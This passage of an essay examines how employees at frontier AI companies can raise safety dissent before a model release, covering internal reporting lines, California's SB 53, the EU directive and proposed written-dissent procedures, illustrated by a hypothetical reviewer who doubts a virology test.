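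OpenAI has had an anonymous 24-hour "Integrity Line" since April 2024 for employees who would rather not go to their manager or to the human resources, compliance or legal teams. The company's Raising Concerns Policy covers AI safety issues as well as breaches of law or company rules, so on paper Farah could use the line without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

What would happen next is less clear. OpenAI said in its January 2026 announcement that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle potential violations of law or policy. None of these teams is obviously suited to judging a virology test. The security team also questioned employees during the leak inquiry that preceded the October dismissals, so some staff might be wary of making a report that could reach it. Certain issues may go to the board's Audit Committee, according to the announcement, which doesn't mention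 the SSC.

In its scaling policy as of 2025, Anthropic promised employees an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board, a sensible provision because employees did not have to complain to the person they were reporting. But the promise did not cover the concerns of a reviewer who thought a release complied with the policy and was still a bad idea.

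In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to campaigners who had interviewed AI staff about reporting systems. Even a published policy doesn't show how many reports a company received or what it did about them. A company could publish yearly totals for both without identifying anybody, if it received more than a handful of reports.

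Outside reviewers could provide another route for dissent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety rules, partly by interviewing staff. It cites research suggesting that employees may tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to reviews of this kind. But the paper also lists self-censorship as an obstacle, and a compliance review doesn't assess whether the company's rules are good enough.

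### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest AI models. A safety committee reviewer employed by the company would almost certainly qualify. An engineer on another team who notices a problem might not, and neither would an outside director.

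A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or company activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

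She can take this information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop her. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

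SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. These duties go further than the voluntary language in OpenAI's announcement, because the company must share reports with directors whether or not managers think it should.

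The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report rule breaches they learn about through work, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Conduct that defeats a rule's purpose counts as a breach even if it doesn't violate the rule's wording. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees. They can report internally or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has its own reporting channel. It is uncertain how much the directive would help a reviewer who works in San Francisco.

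The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, certain security failures, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill does not appear to have passed by late November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

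### A lawful release that seems unwise

None of these protections covers Farah's 10% doubt about the single-attempt virology test. She thinks the company should spend another day on the test, but she hasn't seen anybody hide a result, break a promise or lie to a regulator.

Under SB 53, Farah would first look for a breach of her company's published safety framework. The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking it can be a reportable violation. If her company used OpenAI's framework, she could cite a sentence in it that treats a one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. She could then argue that her committee had wrongly treated the result as an upper bound.

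Ana could answer that the same framework leaves the decision to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and that the committee had considered the single-attempt test along with everything else and judged the model safe enough. Unless Farah could show that nobody had considered the test, she would have a disagreement about judgement and probably no violation to report.

Farah could instead claim that the release poses a specific and substantial danger. The possible harm is substantial, but the danger isn't very specific if there is only a 10% chance that it exists. A court might still decide that a 10% chance of helping someone start an epidemic is enough. No court appears to have ruled on the question, so she would be relying on a guess about what a judge might say years later.

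Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal that would suit Farah better. It would protect any disclosure that the employee reasonably believed would make a catastrophe less likely. Farah could easily meet that standard, because a day of testing would either find the dangerous ability or make everyone more confident that it wasn't there. Companies might reasonably object that almost any disclosure about a powerful model could meet the standard, including some that would help a competitor.

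Even if the law covers Farah, timing is a problem because the launch is a week away. SB 53 requires monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, and the EU directive gives a company up to three months to tell a person who files a report what it has done about it. If Farah's report went to the directors only at the next quarterly deadline, they would on average see it about six weeks after she sent it, which is five weeks after the launch.

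The law can still deter a company from punishing Farah afterwards, but to affect this launch she would need an internal procedure that works within days. For example, she might write half a page by Monday evening that gives her 10% estimate and asks for a one-day test. Ana would add the facts they both accept and the committee's reasons for refusing. On Tuesday, the executive deciding on the launch would have to grant the test or explain the refusal in writing. If Farah still disagreed, the document would go to a director on the SSC, who could ask the full Board to intervene before the launch.

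Nobody in this sequence has to accuse anyone of misconduct. The executive can still refuse, but he has to refuse a specific request, and he can't later claim that nobody told him.

### What the procedures cost

The most obvious drawback of written dissents is delay. If a company reviews 20 releases a year and dissents hold up five of them for three days each, the delays total 15 days. That seems worthwhile if even one dissent prevents a disaster, but executives will notice the delays and may never learn that a disaster was prevented. A member could also misuse the procedure to hold up a product she dislikes for reasons unrelated to safety.

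Short automatic pauses would limit both problems. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any technical employee in a government-run AI project halt a training run immediately, but requiring approval from increasingly senior people for longer pauses. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A release committee could let one member delay a launch by a day and require a second member's support for a longer delay.

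Written objections can also leak. To be useful, Farah's half page has to explain how someone might get dangerous information out of the model, so it would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. It would also interest journalists, competitors and anyone who later sued the company. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less. OpenAI's own reviewers have also seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information. Outside reviewers are another security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their remedies include limiting which files each person can open and recording who opens them, though a log of who read a dissent could make people nervous.

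A procedure may also encourage members to write dissents mainly to protect themselves. If a model later causes harm, the reviewer who objected will look wise and the others careless, so an anxious member has a reason to object to nearly everything. Suppose she files a dissent on 90% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. A committee that starts with a 10% estimate of danger should raise it only to about 11% when she objects:

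**(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 11.1%**

If a committee member objects to everything, her colleagues would be right to give her objections little weight, but they might then overlook the one time she had found a real problem. Asking every objector to name a test or a fact that would change her mind should discourage the emptiest dissents, because a member who always objects would soon run out of tests to propose.

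Managers can also treat the process as a formality. An executive who has to answer each dissent in writing may let a lawyer draft the same careful paragraph every time. The objector would then get a reply but have even less reason to think that anyone had read her dissent.
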